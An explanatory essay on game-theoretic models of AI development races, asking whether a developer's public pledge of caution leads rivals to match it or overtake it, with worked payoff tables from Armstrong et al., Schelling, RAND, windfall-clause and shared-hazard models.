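# Public safety commitments by a first mover in AI development races

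## What it means to commit to safety before rivals choose

In an AI development race, several companies or states each try to be first to build a more capable AI system, and caution slows a competitor down. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes what caution involves: testing a system during development, studying its likely effects on society, abandoning projects that don't meet a high safety standard, and delaying release until there is evidence that the system poses no risk to the public. These steps take time and money that a less careful rival can spend on capability. The rewards for being first may be large, since an early developer can lock in customers and acquire scarce hardware and talent. If a powerful system fails badly, the damage can extend well beyond its developers.

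Most of the formal models assume that caution slows development, that winning is valuable, and that a disaster caused by one developer hurts them all. Askell and colleagues describe where this can lead. One company cuts its safety work to gain a place in the race, the others cut theirs to win the place back, and everyone ends up roughly where they started, with riskier systems. They present this as a pessimistic scenario, not a forecast. Late entrants often beat pioneers, and customers, courts and regulators push companies to be careful. But buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, so Askell and colleagues expect this pressure to be weaker in AI than in older industries.

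Suppose one developer tries to interrupt the slide toward less caution. Before its rivals have decided how careful to be, it publicly binds itself to a safety level, meaning how much speed it will give up for caution. The rivals might relax and match that level, or they might take the lead.

### Best responses and the order of moves

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A developer's best response is the choice that serves it best, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, each developer's choice is a best response to the others', so none can gain by changing its choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two friends choosing between two coffee shops. Each has a favourite, but each would rather sit with the other than alone. There is one equilibrium with both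 friends at the first shop and another with both at the second, and the theory does not determine which will occur.

The order of moves can determine where two friends meet. If one messages the other that she is already in her favourite shop and is about to switch off her phone, the other's best response is to go there. In what economists call a Stackelberg model, one player commits first, the others see it and respond, and the first player chooses with that response in mind.

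The case for committing to caution depends on whether rivals would respond with more caution or less. Safety levels are strategic complements if more caution by one developer makes more caution the best response for the others, and strategic substitutes if it makes less caution the best response. Both are plausible. A rival who slows down removes some of the pressure to hurry, which suggests complements, but also makes the race easier to win and the world a little safer, so that hurrying becomes more attractive, which suggests substitutes.

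### Tying one's own hands

A bargainer can change what the other side will do by making some of his own options worse in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

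Schelling treats this ability to commit as equivalent to having the first move. He distinguishes a plain commitment, which fixes what one will do, from a threat, which fixes how one will react to the other side. The threatened reaction is something one would rather not carry out when the time came. If one would gladly carry it out, Schelling prefers to call it a "warning". A promise is a commitment to the other party, who welcomes it, and an agreement needs one whenever it leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. A threat is often useless without a promise. For example, relentless pursuit alone will not make spies give themselves up, because they also need to hear that those who come forward will go free.

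A developer makes an unconditional commitment when it pledges a safety level regardless of what its rivals do. A conditional commitment, such as "We hold back if you do," combines a promise not to race past a rival that holds back with a threat or warning to race if the rival does not.

Either kind works only if rivals see it and believe it, and the developer then keeps it. Schelling gives an example of how each of these conditions can fail. Two people who bargain by letter may each sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and so lock themselves into incompatible positions. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies, but it had set no base figures, so nobody could have checked whether it had done so, and the plan was hard to believe. A man who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot tell whether he got it. Schelling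 advises tying the bargain to something observable, even if that is not quite what one cares about.

Much of the caution that matters in AI development happens inside the company, where rivals cannot see it. They can see that a release is late, but not how many hours staff spend on safety. The wording of a public commitment can also be unclear. Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. A rival reading it would have to guess which projects count as value-aligned and how close to AGI they must be.

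### One pledge, two races

A pledge of caution can have opposite effects even when it is visible and fully believed, as a small model shows. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to AGI, defined as AI that can substitute for people on most economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by taking resources away from reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. At equal pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If one or both accelerate, each country loses c because of the extra risk they share.

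Accelerating against a cautious opponent therefore raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). Whether that exceeds c decides what kind of race it is. Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the gain from jumping ahead is 0.25 × 8 = 2. These numbers are only for illustration. With a shared cost of 1 the payoffs come out as follows, the first mover's before the rival's:

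| Shared cost c = 1 | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First mover is cautious | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| First mover races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual caution to mutual racing. With a shared cost of 3 the order of the payoffs changes:

| Shared cost c = 3 | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
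|---|---|---|
| First mover is cautious | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| First mover races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call a race a stag hunt when each side prefers to be cautious if the other is cautious and to race if the other races.

Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose at the same moment and leave sequential moves to future work, but their payoff tables can also be used to work out what happens when one country moves first. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the first mover commits to caution, its rival gets 6 for matching it and 7 for racing. The rival races, and the first mover ends up with 3, less than the 5 it would have had if both had raced. In the stag hunt, the rival gets 6 for matching the commitment and 5 for racing, so it matches.

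If nobody moves first in the stag hunt, both developers may race, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium. According to Askell and colleagues, a developer that must guess what its rival will do should be cautious if caution has a higher expected payoff than racing, given the probability p that the rival is cautious. With the numbers above, 6p + 1(1 − p) must exceed 5p + 3(1 − p), so p must exceed two thirds. Two developers that both want mutual caution may still race because neither is more than two-thirds sure that the other will be cautious. A commitment that the rival can see removes the rival's doubt without changing either developer's preferences.

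In the prisoner's dilemma, making the commitment conditional helps in theory. If the first mover promises to be cautious only if the rival is, and to race otherwise, the rival gets 6 from caution and 5 from racing, so it prefers caution. But once the rival has held back, the first mover could get 7 by breaking its promise, so something has to make it keep the promise. In the stag hunt, the first mover gets 6 by keeping the promise and 5 by breaking it, so the promise needs no enforcement and only has to be visible.

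In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gains 1 by racing against a cautious first mover and 2 by racing against one that races. Caution is therefore a strategic complement, since the first mover's caution makes racing less attractive to the rival, but the effect is too weak to change the rival's choice. This result depends on the assumption that a single racer brings the whole shared cost, so once somebody races, holding back protects nothing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. Suppose one racer costs everybody 1 and two racers cost everybody 4. A rival facing a cautious first mover still races, for 7 instead of 6, but a rival facing a racer now holds back, for 3 instead of 2. Caution is now a strategic substitute, and a first mover that pledges it leads the rival to race.

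### Which race is it?

Many people assume that AI races are prisoner's dilemmas. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its opponent's. By this measure, a country that pauses alone loses security, and competition drives spending on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) towards the lowest workable level. The measure leaves out the possibility of disaster, so the conclusion is largely built in. Root (2026) also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, where the equilibrium is mutual sabotage between the United States and China.

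*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher who posts on the forum LessWrong as ikaxas, makes the opposing case by including disaster in the payoffs. If neither side builds superintelligence, each gets zero. A side that builds alone gains W if it keeps control of its system. With probability q it loses control, and everybody suffers D. Building when the rival holds back is therefore a mistake if the expected loss, q|D|, is greater than the expected gain, (1 − q)W, or equivalently if q is greater than W/(W + |D|). If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if ninety-nine times, 1%. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does.

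The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, because it compares only "we both hold back" with "only I build", and the developer loses in neither case. This is surprising, since fear of losing is the usual argument for racing. Fear of losing still matters because it raises the confidence a developer needs in its rival before holding back.

The post's title overstates its result. Below the threshold the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, as the post acknowledges, so the dispute depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is and how they weigh it against victory. One reader objected that winning could mean control of an enormous future and be worth as much as extinction is bad, which would put the threshold back at 50% or higher. Governments may not weigh the outcomes this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could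 accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. By contrast, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that people overrate the value of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Whether a rival matches a first mover's safety pledge depends on the rival's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, not the first mover's. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a rival that puts the chance at 20% will match the pledge, and one that puts it at 2% will take the lead.

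### The first mover need not be the leader

In both tables the two sides are equally strong, which real developers seldom are. The technology leader is the developer ahead in capability and the laggard the one behind, and either of them may be the first mover, the one that commits first. (Abraham and colleagues use "first mover" differently, for whoever reaches AGI first.)

Roussel and colleagues model a leading and a lagging state that each choose to pause or to race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find four kinds of outcome, depending on the size of the gap between the states and how bad the states think a catastrophe would be. In the first, both states find it best to pause whatever the other does. In the second, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. The third is a stag hunt, in which a pause by both is stable if each trusts the other. In the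 fourth, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

If the leader would pause anyway and the laggard would race regardless, an unconditional pledge from the leader achieves nothing. Only a change in the laggard's choice would make the race safer. Who commits can also matter in a closer race. Suppose one developer would match a rival's pause and the other would exploit it by racing ahead. A pledge from the first would be exploited, while a pledge from the second would lead both to pause. The useful pledge therefore comes from the developer more tempted to race, which may also be the less willing to make it.

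Two questions remain about any race in which one developer moves first. Does an unconditional commitment to caution make the whole race safer once rivals have adjusted to it? Does attaching a condition to the commitment help?

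## One-shot races where the fastest developer wins: the order of moves

Formal modelling of AI races largely begins with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Developers in its model can choose any degree of caution, not just whether to race.

Each developer has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A developer that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, which ranges from 0, if it does not mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

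The model leaves a lot out. It assumes that any developer can make its system completely safe by giving up enough speed, and that safety requires no other sacrifice. Only the winner's system ever runs, so the loser's precautions make no difference. Capability and safety share one scale, so a developer that is 0.1 ahead in capability can be 0.1 more careful than its rival and still tie.

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities and choose their safety levels at the same time. The technology leader is ahead by Δ, chooses safety s, and wins ties. The laggard can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, for a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it stays behind, its payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore better for the laggard when es > Δ, that is, when s > Δ/e. The leader can keep its lead with any safety level up to Δ/e, and can be completely safe if Δ is at least e. Armstrong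 and colleagues give Δ/e as the leader's equilibrium safety.

Strictly speaking, the leader can choose any safety level from Δ to Δ/e in equilibrium. A laggard that expects to lose has no reason to prefer one safety level to another, and if it is reckless, the leader has to be too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives a reason to select Δ/e, the top of the range. It adds luck to the same race and finds a single equilibrium, in which the leader's safety approaches Δ/e as the role of luck shrinks.

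When e = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The leader's payoff is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers might reach this outcome gradually, with each cutting its safety a little, then a little more, in response to the others.

### When one side commits first

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider what happens if one developer commits before the other. The results below are not in their paper but follow from its payoffs.

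If the leader commits to a safety level s above Δ/e, the laggard overtakes it with safety just under s − Δ. The laggard has no reason to cut further, since that would only add risk. The leader then gets (1 − e)(s − Δ), which grows with s, so a leader that is going to be overtaken does best to commit to full safety and get (1 − e)(1 − Δ). If the laggard commits first, the leader can always be Δ more careful than the laggard and still stay ahead. Once the laggard has pledged at least 1 − Δ, the leader wins at full safety.

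With e = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1 the outcomes are:

| Who commits first | Winner | Winner's safety | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Leader, to full safety | Laggard | just under 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Laggard, to 0.9 or more | Leader | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The leader loses the race by making the pledge, but its payoff more than doubles because the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 10%. The rival takes the lead and also comes close to matching the leader's caution, so matching and overtaking are not always alternatives.

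Conceding the race by committing to full safety gives the leader a higher payoff than simultaneous choice only if (1 − e)(1 − Δ) > Δ/e, or equivalently Δ < e(1 − e)/(1 + e(1 − e)). This limit on Δ is highest at e = 0.5, where it is 0.2. It falls to about 0.08 at e = 0.9 and to zero at e = 1, because a leader that regards its rival's victory as a disaster never concedes. Conceding therefore suits a leader with a small lead, which would otherwise have to cut safety sharply to keep it. With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, simultaneous choice already gives safety of 0.6. A full pledge would raise safety to 0.7 but reduce the leader's payoff from 0.6 to 0.35, so the public would benefit from the pledge but the leader would not want to make it.

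Intermediate commitments are worse than either extreme. In the example, a leader that commits to a safety level of 0.25 loses to a laggard at 0.15, so the race is more dangerous than it would be with no commitment, and the leader's payoff falls to 0.075. Compared with no commitment, any commitment between 0.2 and 0.3 lowers the winner's safety, and any between 0.2 and 0.5 leaves the leader worse off.

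The commitments also have to be strictly binding. Once the laggard has settled just under 0.9, the leader could reduce its own safety slightly, retake the lead and get nearly 1 instead of 0.45. The laggard would then do the same, and the two would again slide towards 0.2. A laggard that has committed first also has a reason to break its word, since it could then overtake the fully safe leader and get 0.9 instead of 0.5.

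Both developers do better if either one commits than if neither does, but each prefers that the other commit. The leader gets 1 if the laggard goes first and 0.45 if it goes first itself. The laggard gets 0.9 if the leader goes first and 0.5 if it goes first itself. Each therefore has a reason to wait, as in economists' continuous-time stopping games. If the leader could make its caution conditional on the laggard's, it could avoid this standoff, which an unconditional pledge does not let it do.

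The leader's caution invites overtaking here because a developer can be safer only by going slower. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft bachelor's thesis by Currie (2026), separates safety from speed. The leader moves first and divides its output between computing power and safety. The follower, which pays more for computing power, sees this and either outspends the leader or gives up. Spending on safety helps the leader stay in front because the follower has less to fear from losing to a careful winner. A leader that spends little on capability has to spend more on safety to keep the follower from racing. Currie assumes that the leader plays to win, so the thesis doesn't consider the leader conceding. The more a real developer's caution consists of research it can pay for rather than delay, the more it resembles this leader.

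### Pausing from behind

There is also an informal argument, known as "pause from behind", for the laggard to commit first. In it, two developers are racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The first to finish either gains control of the world or loses control of its system, in which case everybody dies. A laggard that is going to lose anyway is better off losing to a careful leader than to a hurried one, so it should stop and let the leader see that it has stopped. The leader can then use its lead to work on safety.

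The argument sets four conditions for the laggard to stop. It has no chance of catching up at current speeds. The leader's own caution will not slow it enough for the laggard to pass. The laggard would rather lose the race and survive than see an AI takeover. Second place brings nothing that would make continuing worthwhile. The leader needs to know if the laggard starts again, to be sure of staying ahead if both resume, and to expect no breakthrough during the pause that would let the laggard catch up.

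Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs support part of this and relax one condition. In the example above, the laggard could overtake a leader at 0.2 by dropping its own safety below 0.1, but it would gain nothing by doing so. Its pledge still raises its payoff from 0.1 to 0.5, so a laggard can gain from pausing even when it is able to catch up. The condition about the leader's own caution matters more. If the leader is about to pledge full safety, the laggard should wait, because it would then get 0.9. The condition about preferring survival requires e to be below 1. At e = 1, the laggard's payoff is zero whenever the leader wins, so it has no motive to make the leader safer.

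The argument works even if the laggard does not think the risk is large and sees only a small chance that the leader will slow down, provided the laggard really had no chance of winning. It depends heavily on that condition, and laggards seldom know that they have lost. The argument's proposer has since mostly abandoned it, arguing that progress may not be smooth enough for the scenario to happen and that a short pause seems far from enough to solve alignment. The second objection also applies to the figures above, which assume that giving up 0.1 of capability always adds 0.1 of safety.

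Some laggards may hold back without a pledge. In the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the laggard refrains from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. A pledge would add little in those cases.

### A third developer

The calculations so far depend heavily on there being two developers. If a third developer, C, is 0.1 behind the second, B, and the leader, A, commits to full safety, B and C race each other with a capability gap of 0.1. B wins with safety 0.2, the same level at which A would have won without the commitment. The commitment changes which developer wins, leaves the danger the same, and halves A's payoff from 0.2 to 0.1.

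With e = 0.5, and with the uncommitted developers choosing at the same moment, pledges of full safety have these effects:

| Who commits to full safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Payoffs of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| A | B | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 |
| B | A | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 |
| C | A | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| A and B | C | just under 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 |
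| B and C | A | 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |

As long as two developers remain uncommitted, the gap between them determines the level of safety. B's pledge helps because it doubles the gap between A and its nearest uncommitted rival. A pledge by A or C does not improve safety. Safety rises sharply only when a single developer remains uncommitted, even if that developer is the weakest of the three. It then needs to be only slightly faster than the most capable committed developer is at full safety.

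Armstrong and colleagues reach a related conclusion in a model without pledges. When developers know each other's capabilities, extra competitors always add danger, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If e = 0.5 and any capability between 0 and 0.5 is equally likely, the average chance of disaster is two thirds with two developers and five sixths with five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar effect in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and speed raises a firm's chance of being first but does not guarantee it. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Commitment devices help in only some of the cases the paper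 considers.

### Luck and secrecy

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the developer with the highest score wins, however small its lead. This is why the laggard almost fully matches a full safety pledge and why a partial pledge backfires. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead give each developer a probability of winning that rises with its lead in score. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness, m. At m = 0 all developers are equally likely to win, and as m approaches infinity the highest score becomes certain to win.

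At m = 10, a developer whose score is 0.1 higher wins 73% of the time. Putting that value into their payoffs, again with e = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, gives the following results. (The chance of a safe outcome now averages over who wins.)

| Who commits to full safety | Chance of a safe outcome | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Leader | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
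| Laggard | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Either pledge still helps both developers, and each would rather the other made it. A leader that concedes now gives up less, since it still wins about three times in ten. A partial commitment by the leader also no longer backfires. If nobody commits, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.45 and the laggard 0.39. If the leader commits to 0.55, the laggard raises its own safety to 0.46 and both payoffs go up. A slightly slower leader is no longer certain to lose, so the laggard has less to gain from cutting corners to pass it.

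Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the path to the technology becomes clearer, and they cite the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, scientists in rival countries were still publishing on nuclear fission. By 1942, American and British officials were much surer of success, and spending on speed rose sharply. If AI follows that course, a modest pledge that would make rivals more cautious early in the race could lose a developer the lead near the end.

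Secrecy about the pledge has very different effects from secrecy about the capabilities behind it. Suppose that, in the race without luck, the leader is fully safe but the laggard cannot see this. The laggard assumes that the leader has chosen its usual safety level of 0.2, so it chooses 0.1, as it would in the simultaneous game. It then unexpectedly wins the race, with a 90% chance of disaster. This outcome is worse than if the leader had chosen 0.2.

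Now suppose the pledge is visible but capabilities are not. Each developer knows only its own capability, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.5. Without pledges, Armstrong and colleagues' formula for this case gives an average safety of 0.22, compared with 0.33 when capabilities are public and 0.5 when developers do not know even their own. If one developer visibly commits to full safety, the other cannot tell how much safety it must cut to win. Its best response is a safety level between 0.75, if its own capability is 0, and 1, if its capability is 0.5. The average chance of a safe outcome rises to 0.92.

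That figure assumes that the pledge reveals nothing about the developer's capability. In practice a developer might pledge caution because it is far ahead, or because it is so far behind that it has little to lose, and rivals would try to infer its position from the pledge. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, leave private information out of their analysis because a pledge also signals the developer's hidden capability.

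*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows that when a race goes on for some time, hidden capability also makes it harder for firms to keep holding back. The longer the lag between a firm's internal progress and its public releases, the larger the lead it can build before anyone responds if it stops holding back.

### Pledging the prize

A developer can also commit to sharing its winnings without committing to a safety level. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI firms promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI, mainly to spread the benefits. Bova and colleagues added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model and found that it also makes the race safer.

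If the winner gives much of the prize away, enmity falls because winning is worth less compared with losing. A laggard then has less reason to risk a disaster to overtake. In the running example, cutting enmity e from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the leader's equilibrium safety from 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to 0.1/0.25 = 0.4.

The share that firms must pledge depends on what they think of the recipients. Bova and colleagues measure this on the same scale as enmity, from 0 (a donation is as good as keeping the money) to 1 (it is as bad as a disaster). To halve enmity, e, firms must pledge half the prize if they rate the donation at 0, and two thirds if they rate it at 0.5, as bad as a rival's victory. At the second rating, a pledge of eight ninths would bring full safety, raising the leader's payoff from 0.2 to 0.56 and the laggard's from 0.1 to 0.5. The leader would keep its lead and do better than if it conceded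 the race.

In Bova and colleagues' version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so no firm can benefit from a safer race while keeping its own winnings. They find that firms gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous. But the promise comes due just after a firm has won a race to transformative AI, when it may be powerful enough to obstruct any court that tries to enforce it.

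A first mover could also pledge alone. The laggard's enmity limits the leader's safety, so if the leader promises half the prize to recipients the laggard values as highly as the laggard's own victory, the leader's safety still gets the full increase, from 0.2 to 0.4, without the laggard signing anything. If the laggard dislikes the recipients as much as it dislikes the leader winning, the leader's safety stays the same. If it dislikes them more, for example with an enmity of 0.75 toward them, its overall enmity rises to 0.625 and the leader's safety drops to 0.16.

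The forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* points out that technology executives are often politically active and at odds with each other. If the winning firm's managers choose who receives the windfall, preventing a particular rival from winning could matter more than it does now. The post proposes naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every firm.

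In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a pledge of this general kind. If stockholders approve, it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund inside the company (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Anthropic ruled out lobbying and political giving but said little else about who would receive the money. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, describes the 5% as a minimum. Even if rivals valued the fund's recipients as highly as their own success, giving away 5% of the prize would only lower e from 0.5 to 0.475 and raise the leader's safety in the example from 0.2 to 0.21.

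## Shared-hazard models: do rivals slow down when one developer does?

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the only danger comes from the winner's system, whereas in a shared-hazard model every developer's work adds to one danger that they all face. A developer that slows down makes everyone a little safer even if it loses, but it gives its rivals a better chance of winning. The rivals' response determines how much safety its restraint adds, and often whether the first mover gains or loses by committing.

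### Why the response matters more than the cost

Suppose two developers are in a Nash equilibrium, where each has chosen its best speed given the other's. If one commits to going slightly slower, it loses very little directly, because its payoff is almost flat near its best choice. Halving the slowdown cuts this direct loss to a quarter but only halves the rival's reaction. For a small enough pledge, the rival's reaction therefore affects the developer's payoff more than the direct loss does.

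Let U be the first mover's payoff, x its speed, y its rival's speed, and R(x) the rival's best response. U changes with x at the rate Uₓ + U_y·R′(x). At the equilibrium, Uₓ is zero, and U_y is negative because a faster rival hurts the first mover. If the two speeds are strategic complements, R′ is positive, so the first mover gains by committing to go slightly slower than its equilibrium speed. If they are strategic substitutes, R′ is negative, so it gains by committing to go slightly faster.

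*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) introduced the distinction between strategic substitutes and strategic complements. It studies a firm whose actions in one market change its costs in another, and so change what its competitors do there. Whether an aggressive move (a lower price or a higher output) helps the firm depends on which of the two the competitors' products are. Firms that compete on price are the usual example of complements. If one commits to a higher price, its rival raises its price too, and both earn more.

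The rival usually earns more than the first mover because, by charging slightly less, it can take some of the first mover's customers. Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that, between two identical firms, the second mover does better when best responses slope upward and the first mover does better when they slope downward. A developer whose caution would lead a rival to be cautious therefore has a reason to commit, but a stronger reason to wait for the rival to commit first.

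This applies only to small steps and to payoffs that change smoothly, so it fits the one-shot race with luck, where the leader gained from a modest pledge, but not the race without luck, where partial pledges backfired.

### A race with a shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a model that can be used to calculate whether rivals slow down or speed up when one lab slows down. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research stays at 5%, and each lab picks one research share x for the whole period. A more cautious lab chooses a smaller x.

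Cutting the share of compute a lab spends on research delays it less than proportionally. Compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches the later stages, and quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. With Gan's numbers, the period lasts T(x) = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83√(50%/x)) months at a research share of x. That is 18 months at a 50% share, 22.1 months at 25%, and 69 months at 0.06%.

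Delay makes the period safer because safety knowledge keeps accumulating. Each year of safety research multiplies the danger at every later capability level by 0.36. But delay also exposes the world to existing systems for longer. With Gan's baseline numbers, the gain in knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. Without any learning, slowing down would only add danger, so labs would not slow down either when racing or under a common rule.

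In this model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. If a lab's chosen pace carries a cumulative hazard H(x), the industry's hazard is the average of the labs' H(x), and everybody survives with probability e raised to minus that average. The hazard is set so that three labs at 50% research face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Each surviving lab has a basic value B, and one also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Gan allocates the prize with a logit contest, in which each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ = 0.075, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three were level. Labs also discount the future at a rate r of 0.25% a month.

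Suppose three labs compete for a prize worth 3B. If one lab delays for another month, it loses 0.25% of its payoff to discounting. Its chance of winning the prize also drops by 0.075 × ⅓ × ⅔, or 1.7 percentage points. That loss is worth 0.05B, or 2.5% of the 2B the lab expects if everyone survives. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it improves everybody's chance of survival by at least 2.75%. Because the lab accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, it accepts the delay only if the same delay by all three labs would cut the hazard by three times as much, about 8.3%.

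In general, this hurdle is Nr + κ(N−1)π, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB). Under a common rule that moves every lab together, the hurdle is only r, or 0.25%, because no lab's odds of winning change and the benefit of lower hazard to every lab counts. Racing labs stop slowing down when another month of delay is still worth 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

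### The sign of the response

In this model, a lab's restraint affects its rivals' choices between speed and safety only by raising their chances p of winning the prize. The survival probability is a product of one factor per lab, so one lab's extra care raises a rival's payoff by the same proportion at every speed the rival could pick, which by itself leaves the rival's choice unchanged.

A rise in a rival's chance of winning, p, affects its incentive to speed up in two opposing ways. An extra month of speed changes that chance most when p is close to one half, so a rival whose chance rises from a third towards a half can gain more from hurrying. But its expected payoff also rises, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. The gain from a month of speed, as a fraction of that expected payoff, is κΠp(1−p)/(B + Πp), which falls as p rises if Πp² > B(1−2p). At equal odds, p = 1/N, this condition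 becomes Π/B > N(N−2).

Near the equilibrium, rivals slow down if the prize is larger than N(N−2) times a lab's basic value, and speed up if it is smaller.

| Number of labs | Rivals slow if Π/B exceeds | The same threshold as the prize's share of industry value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | one half |
| 4 | 8 | two thirds |
| 5 | 15 | three quarters |

With two labs, the rival always slows when the other does. Each lab starts with even odds of winning, the point at which speed affects the odds most, so the rival's better odds only give it more to protect. With more labs, rivals slow only if commercial leadership is worth far more than surviving as a company. That threshold does not depend on the probability of catastrophe, which affects how fast everyone goes but not whether rivals speed up or slow down in response to a small change. In the stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma tables,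 by contrast, a rival's estimate of that probability determined whether it would match a pledge.

Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of 3B, which is exactly on the boundary. Rivals don't respond to a small pledge there, so the general result about first movers gives no reason to commit in either direction. Larger changes do affect rivals. At this prize, a lab's gain from speed is highest when its odds of winning are exactly one third, and it falls from 2.5% a month to 2.25% if they rise to one half. The gain also falls if the odds drop, so rivals would slow down whether the first mover slowed down or sped up.

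The labs fall on the boundary only because of the inputs chosen. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's value, then fits κ so that racing labs choose 50% research. That target fixes only the product κπ, so a larger prize with a weaker effect of speed, or a smaller prize with a stronger effect, would fit equally well and move the labs to one side of the boundary or the other.

### One restrained lab among three

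Gan then holds one lab at a lower research share and calculates the equilibrium between the other two. The table also lists the labs' payoffs in units of B. These payoffs are not in the paper but follow from its formula.

| Restrained lab's research | Each rival's research | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if every lab had the restrained share | Portion of the common rule's gain | Restrained lab's payoff | Each rival's payoff |
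|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint (50%) | 50% | 75% | 75% | none | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% | 0.38 | 1.0 |

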